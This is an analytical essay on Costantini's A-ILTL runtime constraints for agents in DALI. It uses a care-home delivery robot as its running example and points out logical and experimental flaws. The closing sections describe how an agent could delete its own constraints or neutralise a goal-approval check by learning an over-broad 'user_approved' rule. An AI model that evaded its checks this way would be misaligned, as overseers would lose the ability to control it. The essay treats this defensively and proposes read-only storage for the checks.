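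One interval operator cannot contain another. This keeps the logic as simple to compute with as ordinary linear temporal logic, but many requirements have an "eventually" inside an "always". Programmers can often get round the restriction by taking the times from the agent's records. For R1 with a deadline, they could write:

```
EVENTUALLY(T, T1; 1m) settled(Q)
    :: accepted_P(Q):T, T1 = T + 30m
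    ÷ alert_nurse(Q)
```

The part after `::` is the context, which supplies values for the variables. It finds a record that the robot accepted request Q at time T and sets T1 to 30 minutes later. By then, `settled(Q)`, which the home can define as "delivered or reported", must be true. The robot checks once a minute, and the part after `÷` is the reaction if the deadline is missed. Costantini has a similar constraint for a bank's cash machine, where the agent alerts an operator if a customer has not left the room after five minutes.

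Until the deadline, the agent provisionally treats the constraint as satisfied. Success can also have a consequence. In another of Costantini's examples, someone wants to lose five kilograms by 10 June. She starts a stricter diet if she fails and goes back to a normal one if she succeeds.

### How early the battery alarm must sound

The number after the semicolon sets how often the agent checks. Because a violation can occur between two checks, the alarm for R3 needs a margin. Suppose the robot checks its battery every ten minutes and uses up to 0.8 percentage points of charge a minute. The charge can then fall by 10 × 0.8 = 8 points between checks. With an alarm at 10 per cent, the robot could pass one check at 10.5 per cent and be down to 2.5 per cent at the next. The alarm must be set at 10 + 8 = 18 per cent:

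```
ALWAYS(start; 10m) L >= 18
    :: charge(L), not at(dock)
    ÷ call_nurse
```

A robot that passes a check at exactly 18 per cent has at least 10 per cent left at the next one, so the alarm always sounds before the robot violates R3. But it may sound when the charge has already reached 10 per cent, which is too late for the robot to do anything about it. The way back to the dock can take 15 points. If the robot is supposed to react by driving home, the threshold has to include these as well:

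| Minutes between checks | Threshold for an alarm before the violation | Threshold for a safe return |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 33 |
| 5 | 14 | 29 |
| 1 | 10.8 | 25.8 |

As checks become more frequent, the values in the last column approach 25 per cent. P3 already sends the robot back at this level, because the battery controller reports a low charge without waiting for a periodic check. The home could leave the return journey to P3 and use the constraint at 18 per cent to catch failures of P3. This would cause some false alarms, since a robot that starts back at 25 per cent can drop below 18 per cent on a long but normal journey.

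### Expected events and breaking events

Some requirements apply only after a certain event, and others stop making sense after one. Costantini covers both with what she calls evolutionary expressions. Her example is a battery-powered robot that should have enough charge for six hours after it recharges. The delivery robot uses at most 72 points in 90 minutes, so a full battery should still be at 28 per cent or more after that time:

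```
full_charge_P:T :
    ALWAYS(T, T + 90m) charge(L), L > 25
    :::  delivery*
    :::: evacuation
    |    alert_possible_fault
    ||   recharge
```

The first line names the event that starts the check, a full charge at time T. The event after `:::` is expected and does not affect the requirement. The asterisk means that this event can occur any number of times. The event after `::::` is a breaking event, after which the requirement no longer applies. If staff use the robot to carry equipment during an evacuation, it may well use more than 0.8 points a minute.

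The last two lines are countermeasures. If the charge falls to 25 per cent after ordinary deliveries, the expression is violated, and the robot warns the staff that the battery or the charger may be faulty. If there has been an evacuation, the expression is broken, and the robot just recharges. Costantini also describes a third kind of countermeasure, which stops an event from doing damage. For example, when a traffic jam blocks an ambulance, the agent sends a helicopter or a boat, whichever is faster. Similarly, the delivery robot could pass a lunch to a second robot when a trolley blocks the corridor.

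Costantini's definition of "broken" changed between the two papers. In 2012, she required both a breaking event and a failure of the constraint. In her cash machine example, the machine should stay stocked for eight hours after a refill, a robbery is the breaking event, and calling the police is the countermeasure. Under the 2012 definition, the agent would not call the police if enough money remained after a robbery. In the later paper, she treats an expression as broken as soon as the breaking event occurs. This works better for the cash machine, but it also sends the delivery robot to recharge after an evacuation that hardly used its battery.

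Costantini argues that proofs before deployment can't replace such checks, because the number of possible event sequences is unlimited. For a resource that some agents supply and others consume, she expects a proof to show only that it never runs out if supply is generous and consumption is modest. This understates the value of a proof a little, since designers could also learn from it how much supply is enough and how much consumption is safe. But a check at run time can respond to the actual level, limiting consumption to small amounts as the stock runs low and blocking it below a threshold.

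### A rule for dropping goals

The constraint that bears most directly on new behaviour is the one that makes an agent drop unapproved goals. Costantini prints it like this:

```
ALWAYS
    goal(G),
    not designer_specified(G) OR not user_approved(G)
    ÷ drop(G)
```

The constraint is meant to make the agent drop unapproved goals, but by her definition, the reaction after `÷` runs when the condition before it fails. With `ALWAYS`, the condition fails for any goal that the designer specified and the user approved, so the agent would drop exactly those goals and keep the others. `NEVER` gives the intended result, because a `NEVER` constraint fails when the agent has an unapproved goal.

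Even with `NEVER`, it is not obvious how much approval a goal needs. The formula requires both, since the agent drops a goal that lacks either one. In the text, Costantini writes that the agent must constantly verify conformity to the specification "or however adherence to user approval", which suggests that one of the two is enough. Four goals show the difference:

| Goal | Designer specified it | User approved it | Printed rule | Rule with `NEVER` | Either approval is enough |
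|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deliver Mrs Weber's soup | yes | yes | dropped | kept | kept |
| serve the soup at her door | yes | no | kept | dropped | kept |
| fetch her glasses, at a nurse's request | no | yes | kept | dropped | kept |
| wake Mr Moreau | no | no | kept | dropped | dropped |

The second row shows a harmless subgoal. When the robot reaches Mrs Weber's door, P1 creates the goal `serve(soup, weber)`. The designer wrote this goal, but the nurse approved a delivery and doesn't know about `serve`. Prolog's `not` treats a missing approval as a refusal, so under the strict rule the robot drops the subgoal. Mrs Weber gets no soup, the nurse gets no report, and the robot has violated the version of R1 with a deadline.

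The looser rule would let the robot serve the soup, but it would also allow any goal a nurse approves in a hurry. Another solution is to let a subgoal inherit approval from the goal it helps achieve. This needs a restriction too, because waking Mr Moreau is also a means of delivering his lunch. Subgoals could inherit approval only if they appear in plans the home has verified. The robot could then pursue `serve` without separate approval, but `wake` would need a nurse's consent.

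If the robot checks its goals every ten minutes, it can sound its horn outside Mr Moreau's door long before it drops the goal of waking him. Metarules can apply to objectives as well as actions, so it would be safer to check a goal with `solve_not` before the robot adopts it, and to keep the periodic constraint for approvals that staff later withdraw. In DALI, the agent language of Costantini's group, the programmer also has to write the code for dropping a goal. For the robot, that code has to cover what to do with a tray of soup it no longer intends to deliver.

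#### "Always" or "whenever"

The confusion over `ALWAYS` goes beyond this one rule. Costantini's office heating example uses it as defined. The temperature must always be between 19 and 21 degrees from eight to five, and if it is not, the agent corrects it with the cheapest source of energy. But in another rule, `ALWAYS` introduces the condition that the last recharge was more than six hours ago, and the reaction is to recharge. Taken literally, this rule triggers a recharge as soon as the robot has finished charging, and stops applying once six hours have passed since the last recharge.

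Such rules make sense if `ALWAYS` means "whenever", so that the reaction runs when the condition is true. Costantini and colleagues use it that way for an agent whose context changes, for instance when it finishes a video game and goes to help children with their homework. The agent then has to discard the rules of the game and load those of the new context.

`NEVER` also causes trouble in an example borrowed from the logician Marek Sergot, who asked how Romeo and Juliet could marry under Swiss family law without their parents' consent. As minors they can't marry each other, but married people count as adults. They could each marry someone else, get divorced and then marry each other, which takes at least 24 months. Killing their spouses instead of divorcing them takes 12 months, so an agent that only looks for the fastest plan would choose that.

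To exclude such plans, Costantini and colleagues write statements such as "killing counts as murder" and "murder counts as unethical", and add a `NEVER` constraint against plans that contain an unethical action. After `÷`, where the recovery belongs, they put `execute_plan(P)`, so by their own definition the agent would respond to an unethical plan by carrying it out. They obviously mean that the agent must never execute the plan, and `drop_plan(P)` would express that.

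An experienced programmer would notice most of these problems when first running the code. They are still a weakness in a method for preventing unwanted behaviour, because someone has to write the checks correctly and nothing verifies them. Before a constraint is used in the home, a model checker could at least test it on a small model.

### The experiment in DALI

DALI extends Prolog with events and actions. It records what the agent has perceived and done as time-stamped past events, hence the notation `accepted_P(Q):T`. It also has internal events, which are conditions that the agent tests at regular intervals so that it can react to its own conclusions.

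Costantini's one experiment measures running time. An agent adds up to 500 random numbers to a queue and then removes them, and the queue must never contain the same number twice, which is a simple `NEVER` constraint in A-ILTL. In an application, this constraint would stop customers from repeating a request before the agent has dealt with the first one. She compared a DALI program with one in plain Prolog, because she knew of no competing system. Prolog was slightly faster for short queues and DALI was faster for long ones. She concludes that the new constructs have acceptable overhead and even improve efficiency.

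The printed programs don't support this conclusion, because the DALI program contains no A-ILTL constraint. Before adding a number, the program checks whether its past actions include adding that number. This test is ordinary Prolog in the procedure that adds numbers. The experiment also leaves out the frequency of checks, which would have been hard to reproduce in Prolog. It therefore compares two ways of storing a queue, as a list in Prolog and as numbered past actions in DALI.

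Even that comparison is doubtful. The Prolog program prints the entire queue each time it adds or removes a number, which comes to 40,000 printed numbers for a queue of 200. The DALI program, as published, has no such output, so printing alone might explain why Prolog falls behind as the queue grows.

The Prolog program also mishandles duplicates. When it draws a number that is already in the queue, it creates a second, empty queue. From then on it compares new numbers with only one queue at a time, so duplicates can get in. With only about 300 possible numbers, the first duplicate is likely within about 21 draws.

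The DALI test has a different problem, which would appear only once the agent was in use. The test searches everything the agent has added, including items it has since removed. Unless the old records expire, a nurse who ordered soup for Mrs Weber on Monday could not order it again on Tuesday.

More fundamentally, the experiment doesn't count violations. To test whether self-checking makes agents more trustworthy, one could plant faults such as P6 and P7 in a set of agents and record how many the constraints catch and how often they raise a false alarm. Costantini also mentions a trial in smart buildings, where agents managed energy room by room, and calls the outcome encouraging without giving figures. The journal version of her paper came out in March 2022, before she posted the preprint in February 2024.

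### What a round of checks costs

Costantini also estimates the cost of checking by calculation. If the agent has f expressions and checks them all at the same frequency, one round takes time of the order of:

```
f · m  +  f · (if_eval + max_eval + if_viol_or_broken)
```

Here m is the time needed to fetch one expression from memory. The other three terms are the times needed to decide whether the expression currently applies, to evaluate its condition, and to determine whether it is violated or broken. If the robot has 40 expressions, and each takes one millisecond to fetch and nine for the other three steps, one round takes 0.4 seconds, during which the robot suspends its other activities. This hardly matters if it checks once a minute, but checking every second would take up 40 per cent of its time.

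The total grows in proportion to the number of expressions. It also grows with the agent's history, because the first and last terms in the brackets include searches of that history, which gets longer every day unless someone decides what to delete. A condition about all 20 residents takes longer to evaluate than a condition about one, and countermeasures take additional time. Costantini advises designers to use as few expressions as possible and to match their frequency to how fast the environment changes.

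### When the checker believes the same falsehood

None of these checks would have helped Mr Moreau when his bed sensor was broken. A statement holds in A-ILTL if the agent's program entails it, and the metarule for `enter` looks up `asleep(moreau)` in the same belief base as the plans. Without that belief, the metarule does not block `enter`. Likewise, if the battery gauge sticks at 40 per cent, the constraint for R3 passes every check until the robot stops in the corridor.

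Self-checking can catch a false belief only if the belief conflicts with other information the robot has. The charge should fall while the robot drives, so the home could add a constraint that the reading must change during any half hour of driving. This would expose the stuck gauge, as long as the robot measures its driving time separately.

A general version of this idea predates Costantini's paper. In *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement*, Anderson and Perlis aim to make programs less brittle. They argue that an agent should be able to notice when something is wrong, assess it and guide a solution into place, a process they call the metacognitive loop. *Toward Domain Neutral Human Level Metacognition* defines an anomaly as a discrepancy between what the agent expects and what it observes. Possible responses include ignoring the anomaly, getting help and using trial and error.

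In the stuck-gauge example, a robot using the loop might notice that the gauge still shows 40 per cent after a long drive, although the robot expected about 30. It would conclude that either the gauge or its own record of the drive must be wrong, and then ask a nurse or return to the dock to see how long charging takes. In Costantini's approach, a designer would have chosen both the condition and the reaction beforehand. The agent monitors only the aspects that a designer considers relevant, whereas the loop is supposed to monitor the whole system. Costantini suggested in 2012 that a set of A-ILTL rules could serve as a kind of metacognitive loop.

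The loop could cover faults that no designer thought of, if the agent has suitable expectations. Somebody still has to write these or have the agent learn them. In *The Metacognitive Loop*, Haidarian, Dinalankara and colleagues accept that nobody can prepare a fix for every possible failure, but claim that a finite set of strategies for handling anomalies is enough. In a care home, though, improvising is also a risk, because a robot that finds a solution by trial and error behaves in ways that nobody has approved. A nurse might prefer a robot that stops and calls her.

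### Who may change the checks

In the metacognitive loop, an agent may also alter the parts of itself that make its decisions. Costantini similarly allows a repair to add or remove rules in the agent's program, and Costantini and colleagues have an agent replace its planning module when it has failed to reach an important goal in time. The old proofs don't cover the program that results from such a repair, and the repair might also disable the checks.

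Costantini distinguishes an object layer, which contains the agent's ordinary rules, from a check layer, which contains the A-ILTL constraints. Repairs add and remove rules in the object layer. But she also says the constraints can be part of the agent program, and she describes no mechanism for keeping the two layers separate. An agent that can rewrite its own program file could therefore delete any constraints in it.

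The robot could even neutralise a check without touching it. The goal-dropping rule depends on the predicate `user_approved`, and someone has to define that predicate with ordinary rules. Suppose the robot notices that nurses approve nearly every request marked urgent and learns this rule:

```
user_approved(G) :- urgent(G).
```

The robot still checks the constraint on schedule. But if it classes Mr Moreau's lunch as urgent after three failed deliveries and treats waking him as part of the same task, it now has approval to wake him.

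In the version by Costantini and colleagues, another metarule that blocks any command to delete a protected rule apparently can't protect the checks. Their axioms apply only to statements that contain no names, and such a command would have to refer to the rule by its name. The interpreter or the hardware therefore has to protect the checks, much as Schneider requires that a program be unable to corrupt its monitor.

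The home could keep the delivery robot's metarules, its constraints and the definitions they depend on in storage that the robot can read but not write to. The robot could still propose changes. If it learns that Mrs Weber must not eat nuts, it can send the new rule to a nurse and withhold the walnut cake until she answers. A proposal to widen `user_approved` should have no effect until someone has read it.
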